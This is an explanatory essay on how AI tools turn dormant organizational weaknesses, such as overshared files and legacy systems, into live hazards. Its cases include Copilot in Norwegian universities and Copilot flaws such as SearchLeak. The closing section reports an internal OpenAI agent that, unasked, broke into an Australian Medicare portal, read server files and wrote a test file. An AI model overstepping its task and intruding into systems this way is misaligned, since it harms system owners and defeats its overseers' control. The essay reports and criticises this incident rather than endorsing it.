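# How capable AI turns dormant organizational weaknesses into live hazards

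## Why some weaknesses did little harm while exploiting them took work

A dormant weakness is a flaw in an organization's systems, records or procedures that has existed for some time without causing notable harm. Most organizations have several. For example, a payroll spreadsheet sits in a folder that the whole staff can open. A server's software lacks a fix that its maker published years ago. An archive puts scanned letters online with names blacked out on most pages but legible on a few. Often somebody knows about the flaw and has reasonably put other work first.

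Dormant weaknesses stay harmless partly by luck and partly because of friction, meaning the time, skill, money or attention needed to exploit them. Thousands of employees may have access to a payroll spreadsheet, but none of them has a reason to go through the folders one at a time and find it. If friction falls far enough, a weakness becomes a live hazard, even if the weakness itself hasn't changed. A live hazard is one that we should expect a person or system to trigger in ordinary conditions.

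Artificial intelligence matters here because it is good at much of the work that made weaknesses hard to exploit. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read documents in bulk and write working computer code. With tools such as a browser or a command line, they can also act as agents, pursuing a task over many steps. How far this reduces the effort needed to exploit a given weakness is an empirical question, and the answer differs a good deal between, say, a file server and a biology laboratory. The idea that such effort provides protection is much older than LLMs, and lawyers, accident researchers and economists each worked out a version of it.

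### Four kinds of friction

Suppose a small manufacturer has left an old customer database on a server that anyone can reach over the internet. A thief must first discover that the server exists and has a flaw, and then needs the skill to get the data by exploiting it. The database may hold 200,000 free-text records, only a few dozen of them worth anything, and finding those takes a lot of reading. Finally, the thief has to make money from the records by selling them or by extorting the company or its customers.

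A tool can remove one of these obstacles and leave the others in place. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher who studies the economics of online crime, described a clear case in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). Criminals could steal bank passwords cheaply and in bulk, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thieves therefore needed "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route, and each mule could be used only once or twice. Stolen credentials, by anecdotal accounts, sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Because the difficulty of recruiting mules limited the trade, a program that doubled the supply of stolen passwords would have changed very little.

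When AI makes a step easier, a dormant weakness becomes a live hazard only if the difficulty of that step was what had kept people from exploiting the weakness.

### Practical obscurity in American law

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when nothing forbids finding or assembling it, but doing so takes a lot of work. The phrase became established in American law through *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 22, 1989. The FBI kept criminal histories, or "rap sheets", on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, to request the rap sheet of Charles Medico. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organized crime figures. The requesters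 wanted only information that was already on public record somewhere, such as arrests and convictions. An appeals court agreed with them, reasoning that a person has little privacy left in facts that anyone can look up at a courthouse.

The Supreme Court reversed. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might gather from courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He pointed out that nobody would need the statute to obtain the summaries if they were freely available, and that 47 of the 50 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public. The Court concluded that rap sheets on private citizens were exempt from disclosure as a category, so cases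 need not be weighed individually. The U.S. Department of Justice, which had won the case, called the ruling "a strikingly broad victory for the Government" in a newsletter item, *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989).

All nine justices agreed on the result, but two of them disliked the categorical rule. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, imagined a rap sheet showing that a congressional candidate had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier, which obscurity would also hide. The ruling also had a narrower effect than the phrase suggests. It allowed the government to withhold a compilation it had made, but a private person could still tour the courthouses and make the same one. In 1989 the labour involved was enough to deter people from doing so.

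Justice Samuel Alito applied similar reasoning to police surveillance in his concurrence in the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012). Officers had attached a GPS device to a suspect's Jeep and tracked it for four weeks. The majority held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because the officers had physically intruded on the vehicle. Alito, writing for four justices, thought the tracking was more important than the attachment, which he considered trivial. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Before GPS devices made it cheap, four weeks of constant surveillance would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified that expense.

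Alito's remedy was to ask whether the tracking went beyond what a reasonable person would have anticipated. For most offenses, he concluded, four weeks plainly did. He left open the case of extraordinary offenses, in which the police might have managed long-term tracking by the older methods, so that the legal line followed the old price of surveillance rather closely. He also conceded a difficulty. Technology changes what people expect, and they may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable, in which case a protection that depends on expectations shrinks along with them. He thought legislatures better placed to deal with the problem. (European data protection law makes effort count in a different place, when it sets the test for whether a person is identifiable.)

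In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden followed the legal theorist Lawrence Lessig in arguing that society restrains conduct through law, markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world. Some physical restraints are deliberate, like a fence. Others, which Surden called latent structural constraints, are practical obstacles that nobody designed but that make an activity too difficult to carry out widely. His main example is court records, which have long contained social security numbers and financial details. When the records were only on paper, finding those details meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and reading through thousands of pages. That work made a statute against trawling the records unnecessary until courts began putting searchable files on public websites.

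Surden's comparison of law with cost explains why such losses come as a surprise. Anyone willing to risk the penalty can break a law, whereas a prohibitive cost stops nearly everyone in advance, without enforcement. The cost is therefore the stronger protection while it lasts, but it lasts only until the technology changes, and it tends to fail abruptly. The effect is the same as repealing a privacy law, except that nobody debated the repeal and few people knew the protection existed. Policymakers rarely examine a restraint that works, especially one they never enacted.

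Friction also has a drawback, as Surden acknowledged, because it hinders legitimate uses along with harmful ones. Paper court files obstructed identity thieves, but also historians, reporters and tenants checking on a landlord. Once the friction is gone, a well-drafted rule can restrict only the harmful uses, which is an argument against simply restoring the friction.

### Latent conditions

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, used the term latent condition for a fault built into an organization that stays harmless until other events combine with it. In "Human error: models and management", a 2000 paper in the *British Medical Journal*, he contrasted latent conditions with active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions originate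 with designers, managers and the people who write procedures. Examples include short staffing and an alarm that staff have learned to ignore. Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. The holes in each slice shift about, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

Reason concluded that nobody can predict which slip will set off the next accident, but an organization can look for its latent conditions and repair them beforehand. This largely applies to dormant weaknesses too, but his model fits them less well in two ways. It is mostly concerned with accidents, in which the holes line up by chance, while an intruder looks for a way through and will try again after failing. Its defences are also mostly deliberate ones, such as alarms, procedures and trained staff. Friction acts as a defence too, but nobody put it there. It does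 not appear in the safety plan, so nobody inspects it or is responsible for noticing that it has weakened.

### What an attack has to earn

Most people neglect basic security precautions and come to no harm, although security specialists traditionally assumed that an intruder will use any available opening and that a defender must therefore close them all. To explain this gap, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attack on a whole population must be profitable on average, across all the people it fails on as well as those it works on. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

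*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks that take hardly any more effort as the number of targets grows, such as a fraudulent email that a program sends to everyone, from attacks that require effort for each victim. Herley reasoned that an attacker of the second kind reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by choosing victims of well above average value. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so few people qualify and most users never encounter most attacks.

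Choosing victims also takes work. If one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, then by Herley's calculation the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest. Such traits are hard to find. An attack can therefore be technically feasible and still lose money, because the attacker cannot tell which targets would be profitable.

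Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduced this line of thought to a formula and asked what LLMs do to it. They call it a toy model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and developing a way to use it

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves for a piece of software with 10,000 users.

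| Invented case | Users affected | Profit per victim | Cost of finding and developing | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people do the work | 10,000 | $0.50 | $50,000 | −$45,000 |
| An AI system does most of it | 10,000 | $0.50 | $2,000 | +$3,000 |
| Skilled people do the work, but demands tailored to each victim bring in more | 10,000 | $6.00 | $50,000 | +$10,000 |

At 50 cents a victim, the attack breaks even at a cost of $5,000. The cost could fall 88%, from $50,000 to $6,000, without the software's users noticing anything, but a further fall to $4,000 would make them worth attacking. This is one way to explain the abruptness that Surden described, since the cost of an activity may fall for years before the decision whether to engage in it suddenly changes. Across many organizations, the change would look more gradual because their break-even points differ.

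The formula also explains why obscure software was safe for so long. According to Carlini and colleagues, a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers concentrated on widely used programs. Cheap automated searching weakens that protection, even when the searching is unreliable. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses roughly a tenth of the proceeds, whereas a hospital or a bank could not tolerate that error rate in its own systems.

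More broadly, Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to have to choose between going deep, spending heavily on one valuable target such as a bank, and going wide, using a crude method that worked a little on millions of people. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for their return, is the standard wide attack. Every victim gets the same threat, because nobody could afford to study a million hard drives to learn what each owner would pay most to protect. An LLM can do that reading, which they tried on the archived emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. In Herley's terms, the cost still rises with each additional victim, but by the price of running a model instead of a person's working day. If that price is low enough, attackers no longer have to choose between deep and wide.

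How soon that happens is less certain than the direction. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, and based their argument on the falling price of LLMs. The formula leaves out the risk of prison, and it leaves out defenders, who can use the same cheap searching to find and fix flaws. Friction can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2014 Herley treated ransomware as one possible strategy among several, effective mainly against people without good backups. By 2025 it was among the most popular ways to make money from a break-in, and tools for running it were readily available.

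Carlini and colleagues deliberately limited the formula to attackers who want money. The Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, came out of curiosity. The vandals who renamed the US Department of Justice's website the "Department of Injustice" in 1996 were making a political point. Intelligence services break into systems to steal secrets or to disable the systems. The difficulty of turning access into money is little or no obstacle to such attackers, because access is often all they want. They still need to find weaknesses and supply the skill and labour to exploit them, but a state can buy a great deal of help with all three.

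### Harm without an attacker

A weakness can also do damage when nobody means any harm. An employee looking for a holiday form opens the wrong folder and reads a colleague's disciplinary record. No one gains, so profit has no place in the sum. What counts is how many people could come across the file and how likely each of them is to do so:

expected finds per year = people with access × yearly chance that each comes across the file

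In another invented case, 4,000 employees have permission to open a confidential file. It is several folders down under an uninformative name, and each employee has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stumbling on it in a given year. The expected number of finds is 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. An administrator who noticed the open permission could justify fixing it later. The company then installs a search tool that looks through everything an employee is allowed to open and answers questions in plain language. If each employee's chance of finding the file rises to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of finds rises to 4 a year.

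Nobody in this example has broken a rule or gained a new permission. All 4,000 people already had access to the file, and they were kept from it only because none of them would have thought to look there. The calculation unrealistically treats every employee alike, when someone who asks the search tool about salaries or redundancies is far more likely to find the file than someone who never uses the tool. Finding the file doesn't always cause harm, either, since many people will close it and say nothing. Still, the calculation shows that restricting access would help. If the organization cuts access from 4,000 people to 40, the expected number of finds returns to 0.04 a year, even with the search tool running.

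## Workplace assistants and files open to too many staff

Many organizations now have a search tool much like the one in that example. Microsoft 365 Copilot, launched in November 2023 and licensed separately, is an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions using the employer's files, which a general chatbot can't access.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to draft a note on next year's office move. Copilot first searches Microsoft Graph, software that connects the organization's emails, calendars, documents, meetings and chats, using an index that matches meanings as well as keywords. It adds what it finds to the employee's request and passes both to a large language model, which writes the note. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search can reach whatever the employee has permission to open, including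 files the employee has never opened and does not know about. Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), a report by Norway's data protection authority, describes the tool as a "clone" of its user, with the same rights and access.

This arrangement works well if everyone's permissions match their work, a rule that security specialists call least privilege. In practice, permissions accumulate. A personnel officer who moves to purchasing, for example, may keep her access to the personnel folders. This is a stale permission, one that has outlived the reason for granting it. Or a project leader in a hurry may share a folder with a group that contains the whole staff. Specialists call this oversharing, which means making files readable by more people than need them, usually through default settings or broad groups. According to Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Pilotere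 Copilot for Microsoft 365*, another common problem is that staff in large organizations easily leave copies of documents with personal data outside the specialist systems meant for them, where nobody classifies them properly.

Microsoft's programs had a search box long before Copilot, so employees could already find some of this material. But to use a search box, they have to suspect that a document exists, think of a word in it and read through the results. Copilot spares them most of that work. It also turns up material nobody was looking for, so employees are more likely to come across files by accident, even though their access hasn't changed. Datatilsynet gives the example of an official collecting material for a policy report. The task need not involve personal data, but with Copilot it may well do so, because the software searches emails, chats and calendar invitations to make its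 answer more relevant. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the selection is left to the software, which treats rough drafts the same as checked final versions.

### The Norwegian trial of 2024

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), with 9,000 staff and 43,000 students, tested Copilot in the first half of 2024 to learn what it would take to become "Copilot ready". The test was part of Datatilsynet's regulatory sandbox, in which the authority advises organizations on real projects while the work is under way. NTNU published its findings on June 17, and Datatilsynet published its own report in November. As far as the authority knew, no other regulator had yet examined Copilot against data protection law.

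NTNU deliberately kept the trial small. In the first phase, five administrators in the IT department tested the technical functions and looked for security problems. They followed up cases of oversharing in particular, and closed off several areas they thought Copilot should not reach. Once they judged the tool safe enough for practical work, the university expanded the trial to 10 users and later to 15.

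Before the first phase, NTNU's data protection officer told the five testers to go through all their files and storage areas so that Copilot would not reach data it shouldn't. The testers replied that they could not review their emails and chat messages because there were tens of thousands of them. The project leader accepted the remaining risk because none of the five had ever handled personnel matters. Five IT specialists could not fully clean up their own accounts, so asking each employee in a personnel department to do the same is unlikely to work.

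The project started from 376 administrative processes at the university, picked out 15 that involved only open information, and chose three tasks that other public bodies would recognize. These were gathering material for an official report and writing a first draft, producing minutes from a meeting, and handling cases by email. In its legal analysis, Datatilsynet narrowed the email task to checking whether an application for a master's programme was complete. The authority asked NTNU to describe how staff would do each task with little more than Word, with the ordinary Microsoft 365 programs, and with Copilot. It also wanted several people to run the same tests more than once.

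Copilot's Norwegian language support arrived only when the practical phase was nearly over, and the team had to change its tests along the way. Skipenes and colleagues published no separate test results because they expected the figures to be out of date already, and they stressed that theirs was not a scientific report. The trial therefore describes a careful organization's experience, but does not measure how many files were open to too many people or how often Copilot brought one up.

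Datatilsynet concluded that weaknesses such as poor access control become visible and are strongly amplified when an organization switches on Copilot. The authority called the tool an "accelerator" that can surface, within seconds, everything its user has permission to open. NTNU decided that it was not ready to introduce Copilot across the university, partly because its information was not in good enough order, and chose to start with selected roles. Datatilsynet recommended the same caution to others, and wrote that it would rarely be responsible or lawful to turn the tool on for a whole organization at once.

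Copilot's ability to condense files quickly made it useful but also caused the concern. In the trial, it summarized large files in minutes, work that could easily have taken a person several days. An organization that wants this speed for some documents but not for embarrassing ones has to separate them first.

Some problems would remain even if every permission were set correctly. When someone applies for two jobs at NTNU, the university has to treat the applications as separate cases, and the assessment in one must not influence the other. A personnel officer may properly have access to both files, and an assistant that searches everything she can open could draw on the first while helping her with the second. Email was a similar problem, because administrators could exclude Teams chats from Copilot's searches but not a user's mailbox. Datatilsynet urged Microsoft to add a setting for that.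 NTNU also didn't expect instructions to staff to solve much. The university had more than 70,000 user accounts, and its project team considered it "utopian" to rely on getting users to behave in a certain way. The team assumed that somebody would do whatever the tool made possible.

### The same weakness, found by a person

In February 2024, while NTNU was preparing its tests, an employee at the University of Agder in Norway found documents with personal data in open Teams folders. The folders had been open since the university began using Teams in August 2018, and the documents contained data on about 16,000 employees, students and outsiders. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder*, the documents included national identity numbers, the number of times students had attempted an exam, and a list of refugees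 from Ukraine with their contact details and settlement status. GRIP's trade press report *Norwegian university fined for GDPR violations when using Microsoft Teams* also mentions exam arrangements for 568 students and a 2014 document listing everyone who had called in sick that autumn.

Datatilsynet decided on September 4, 2024 to fine the University of Agder 150,000 kroner, about €12,700. AI does not seem to have played any part. Datatilsynet's *Infringement penalty to the University of Agder* (2024) mentions no AI tool and describes files that employees could reach by searching in open folders. This was the same weakness that worried NTNU, and an employee came across it after five and a half years.

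Nobody reported finding the files during those years, but this does not show how well obscurity protected them. GRIP notes that the university did not properly log activity in Teams until shortly before the fine, so it could not detect whether unauthorized people had opened the documents. Curious employees may have read them in 2019 and told no one. The fine was roughly 80 euro cents per person affected, which by itself gives a university little financial reason to review its folders.

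File permissions can become too broad suddenly as well as gradually. Statsbygg, the Norwegian government's building and property agency, introduced an error in its Teams setup on October 19, 2023, and a script then spread it to private channels. Digi.no's *Statsbygg* (2024) reported that anyone with a Statsbygg account could look into 57 closed groups and 1,575 channels until April 12, 2024. A permissions cleanup in September 2023 would not have prevented this exposure.

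### Whether an assistant only reveals what was already exposed

People who install these systems often argue that the assistant is not to blame. Aasne Holtklimpen, an architect specializing in Microsoft's AI and compliance products, wrote in a talk abstract that Copilot "doesn't break your security model" and only reveals oversharing that has been there for years. Holtklimpen therefore urged organizations to clean up before they deploy. During the trial, Skipenes and colleagues repeatedly heard a stronger claim, that Copilot brings no new risk because it can do only what its user could already do by hand.

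This correctly describes access rights. Agder also shows that open folders can break the law without any assistant, so an organization that blames Copilot for an exposure is partly blaming Copilot for the organization's own neglect. But the risk to the people named in a file depends on how likely someone is to read it, and the regulator takes that likelihood into account.

In a 2024 breach at the University of Oslo, every employee could open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committees' assessments. The university argued in its notice to Datatilsynet that staff would have found the files only by searching for them or by chance, so it was less likely that anyone had seen them. Datatilsynet accepted that such arguments usually have some validity, but said they would count differently for an organization using Copilot, because the tool easily retrieves information from obscure places that users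 may not know they can open. The same folder with the same permissions could therefore be a more serious breach at a university with Copilot than at one without it. The university was relying on the kind of practical obscurity that the US Supreme Court recognized in 1989, which an organization can itself remove by buying a Copilot licence.

NTNU also found that Copilot could produce judgements about employees that were not in any file, which is stronger evidence against the claim that it reveals only existing information. An employee could read every email and Teams message from a colleague to judge that colleague's mood, which might take many hours, but Copilot would offer a judgement in seconds. That judgement may be false. Skipenes and colleagues observed that Copilot tended to agree with leading questions, such as whether a colleague seemed grumpy that day, and thought it likely to invent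 feelings when it had too little information. The colleague had no way of finding out that anyone had asked.

The objection is most persuasive on the remedy. A tool that finds overshared files quickly can help the people responsible for closing them, provided they use it first. NTNU's five administrators did something close to this. Agder's folders might not have stayed open until 2024 if somebody there had searched for them with a comparable tool. Many organizations would probably find something, since in Datatilsynet's experience, storing personal data where the wrong people can reach it is a very common kind of breach. This is the regulator's impression from the cases it sees, not a survey finding, but the regulator doesn't sell auditing software.

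### What Microsoft and public bodies have changed since

Microsoft has at least partly addressed the mood problem. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) describes a "Workplace Harm filter" meant to stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their workplace communications. Kimmijser works for Microsoft and was reporting on a Dutch impact assessment that, by his account, found four earlier high risks mitigated or reduced. The filter does not limit who can open a file, so it would not protect a salary file that is open to 4,000 people.

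Customers still have to do much of the work on permissions themselves. Datatilsynet had criticized NTNU for assessing the risks of Copilot as a whole when the law requires an assessment of each use or group of similar uses. Public bodies now have more material to help them with these assessments. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a template for them to fill in, and the Danish government's IT agency, Statens It (2026), has produced its own 245-page assessment. In western Norway, the county authority, Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), gave its units a checklist for making their own assessments, including how often to update them and who is responsible for doing so.

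NTNU's later experience suggests that the updating matters. The university gives its staff Copilot Chat, a chatbot version of the product. According to NTNU's *Copilot*, a help page for users, Microsoft was expanding what the chat could do in Outlook, and the university wanted time to assess the consequences for privacy and security. It therefore withdrew the chat from Outlook, the mobile app and the web for employees from March 19, 2026, and for now they can use it only through Teams. They may not use it to process student or employee cases.

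Skipenes and colleagues had warned of this difficulty two years earlier. Microsoft turns on many new functions by default. Administrators who do not want them must notice the announcements, which can mean reading dozens of pages a week, and then turn the functions off. As a result, a customer may be running a rather different product from the one it approved some months earlier.

Universities have taken different approaches. Chambers reports in *University of Manchester becomes first in the world* that the university announced it would give the full Microsoft 365 Copilot to all 65,000 of its students and staff by summer 2026. The University of Helsinki is piloting the paid version while it classifies its data, and will decide only after December 2026 whether to introduce it more widely. Helsinki's order of work is closer to what Datatilsynet recommended. Only Manchester's own logs could show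 whether its faster rollout has exposed more files.

There are few documented cases in which an assistant showed an employee the wrong file and this harmed someone. Warnings that it could happen are much easier to find, perhaps partly because they are exaggerated. But such incidents also tend to leave little trace, because an employee who receives an answer containing a colleague's salary may not realize anything has gone wrong, or may not want to report it.

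### Faults in the assistant itself

The exposures described so far came from overly broad permissions, and Copilot, where it was present, worked as designed. In 2026, Copilot itself also had faults, which call for a different remedy.

From January 21 until early February, Copilot read and summarized emails that organizations had labelled confidential. Such labels are supposed to keep Copilot from using certain material even when the user is allowed to open it, but a coding error made the labels ineffective. Kiteworks wrote that customers learned of the problem only when Microsoft disclosed it weeks later, because they had no independent record of what Copilot had accessed. Kiteworks sells data security products and has an interest in recommending a separate layer of protection, but its central point is sound: the labels and Copilot ran on the same platform, so one error could disable the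 control meant to restrict Copilot. Customers whose permissions were all set correctly would have been affected too.

On June 15, 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed the second fault, a vulnerability it called SearchLeak. It could have let an outside attacker make Copilot search a victim's mail and files and pass on some of what it found. Microsoft had already fixed it, and customers did not have to install anything. PointGuard AI's *Copilot SearchLeak Turns Search Into a Data Drain (CVE-2026-42824)* described it as a demonstrated vulnerability, not a confirmed series of break-ins.

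Broad permissions would have made this fault worse. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explained that a successful attack could have exposed anything the victim was authorized to access. If the victim was one of the 4,000 people with access to a forgotten salary file, the attacker could have reached it without knowing where it was, even if her job didn't require that file. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list*, written for Microsoft administrators, observed that many small teams had assumed they could finish cleaning up permissions after introducing Copilot. That order is hard to defend when outsiders as well as colleagues might be able to read an overshared file.

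### The Binance theft

In October 2026, intruders used Binance's own AI tool in a much larger theft. The cryptocurrency exchange's *Security Incident Update* estimates the loss at about $6.3 billion. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Binance's incident report of November 3. The intruders spent five months working their way into employees' computers, in one case through a fake recruitment process. On October 20 they used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to take the money.

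Binance's account is preliminary, and as Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) noted, it does not establish that an AI system planned or carried out the theft by itself. It also omits what access the tool had, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool ran with the rights of the employee whose computer the intruders had taken over, as Copilot would, or with wider rights of its own. If the tool had access to the developers' systems that it did not need, least privilege might have stopped the intruders there or at least slowed them down. If it only helped them use access they had already stolen more quickly, tighter limits on the tool would have made much less difference.

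## The OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Four months before intruders seeking money broke into Binance, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had asked it to and nobody stood to profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agent internally and had set it to research spending on medicine. The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026), it was the first Australian government system known to have been hacked by AI.

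### What the agent reached

The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time. (Many reports give the date as June 18, which it still was in the United States.)

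According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), researchers, journalists and members of the public can use much of the portal without an account to produce tables on Medicare services, broken down by patients' age range and gender. The tables contain totals and rates, not individual records. An archived copy shows that the site already offered this kind of report in 2015. Its web address still carried the name of the Department of Human Services, which became Services Australia in February 2020. An outdated address is weak evidence about security, but it suggests that the site was not anyone's top priority.

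OpenAI later told Services Australia what the agent had done, in an email that Australia's public broadcaster obtained. The agent had needed no private account or password. It had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, other personal information or credentials. It also did not find that the agent had deleted data or kept a way to regain access.

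OpenAI reported the test file to Services Australia two weeks before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown treated Albanese's claim as the one with the least independent support. The file did no known damage, but it is still worrying because someone who can write to a server can usually do more harm than someone who can only read from it.

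Albanese, too, said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details, and he called the incident's effect on personal privacy "minor". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the information taken from the portal has since become public. The agent reportedly accessed three other systems in June, which Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, described only as potentially compromised.

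### How the warning travelled

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw, and the national cybersecurity agency hears of it | 88 |
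| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |
| September 24 | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI missed the break-in when it happened and found it only in August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took almost another month to write to the Australians. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, at an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked this inbox once a day and missed the message that day. The team found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday and on Monday began checking whether the flaw was real. The agency also had a 24-hour security operations centre, but its analysts did not take up the problem until Monday night, more than four days after the email arrived.

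Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the delay and the manner of the notice. He said the company had taken "way too long" and that its choice of a public mailbox was "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In OpenAI's defence, researchers commonly use that mailbox to report flaws in government websites. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own software had already exploited the flaw, and one would expect a company to report that by telephone. The Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

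Services Australia thus had two dormant weaknesses, the flaw in the portal and the slow route by which a warning reached people who could act on it. In June 2024, GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the Australian National Audit Office had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to 10 recommendations. The audit covered incident handling in general, so it is only indirect evidence about one inbox.

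Checking such an inbox once a day, and leaving the follow-up until after the weekend, is tolerable if most messages come from researchers who found a flaw and did not exploit it, and if a criminal would need weeks to find the same flaw. It becomes risky when attackers get faster. The Australian government expects AI to shorten attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. If that happens, a warning left from Thursday to Monday may be acted on too late to prevent the damage.

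A better-run inbox would have made little difference in this case, though. OpenAI did not write until 83 of the 88 days between the break-in and the confirmation of the flaw had passed. Until then, Services Australia did not know about the flaw, so it was not working on a repair, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

### What the government did

Albanese announced a taskforce and an urgent review on September 24, and said the government would take advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The prime minister's department (PM&C) released the review's *Terms of Reference* that day. The review was to consider what AI companies must report and how quickly, how warnings should move between agencies, whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient, and how agencies could strengthen their own systems.

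The most direct response to the portal's flaw came on September 30, when the government ordered every department to take stock of its old systems and retire them faster. "We can't wait for an old system to fail before replacing it," said Richard Marles, the acting home affairs minister. The government was already carrying out a broader overhaul of its cybersecurity, due to finish by 2030, and the May budget had set aside A$160 million for Services Australia's security.

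The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, grades government bodies on a four-tier scale by how sophisticated an attack they can handle. The Queenslander reported that in November 2025, only 22% of them had at least what it called the third-best rating, and only 35% had reported at least half of their cybersecurity incidents to the directorate in the previous year. Services Australia was therefore not the only agency slow to report problems.

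Departments are to deal with their more important systems first. This rule is sensible, but the Medicare statistics portal would probably have waited a long time under it, because it held no patient records and existed mainly to publish data. Nigel Phair, a former head of the federal police's high-tech crime centre, doubted that any such programme could cover everything. "You don't have the time, the money or the effort," he said of securing all data. He also said that locking everything up would be undesirable, which is plainly true of a site meant for public access.

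The government was aware of the general problem. In the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* on frontier AI (the most advanced models), it told agencies that such models increase the risk from known vulnerabilities, legacy systems and poor security habits, and that agencies face a "vulnerability storm" as a result. iTnews reports that the government advised agencies to fix long-neglected basics and said they did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves.

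The government published and accepted the rapid review's 18 recommendations on November 10. It did not publish the findings behind them, so the public has not learned from the review how long the portal's flaw had existed or whether anyone at Services Australia knew of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official text, the review recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time. It also recommended exploring legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, since a company that expects to be punished for reporting promptly has a reason to delay.

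Albanese announced an AI safety regulator on the same day, with power to impose financial penalties that the government has yet to specify. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The proposals would require companies to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development as well as after its release, so they would cover an agent like this one, which OpenAI had never offered to customers.

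### Who was responsible

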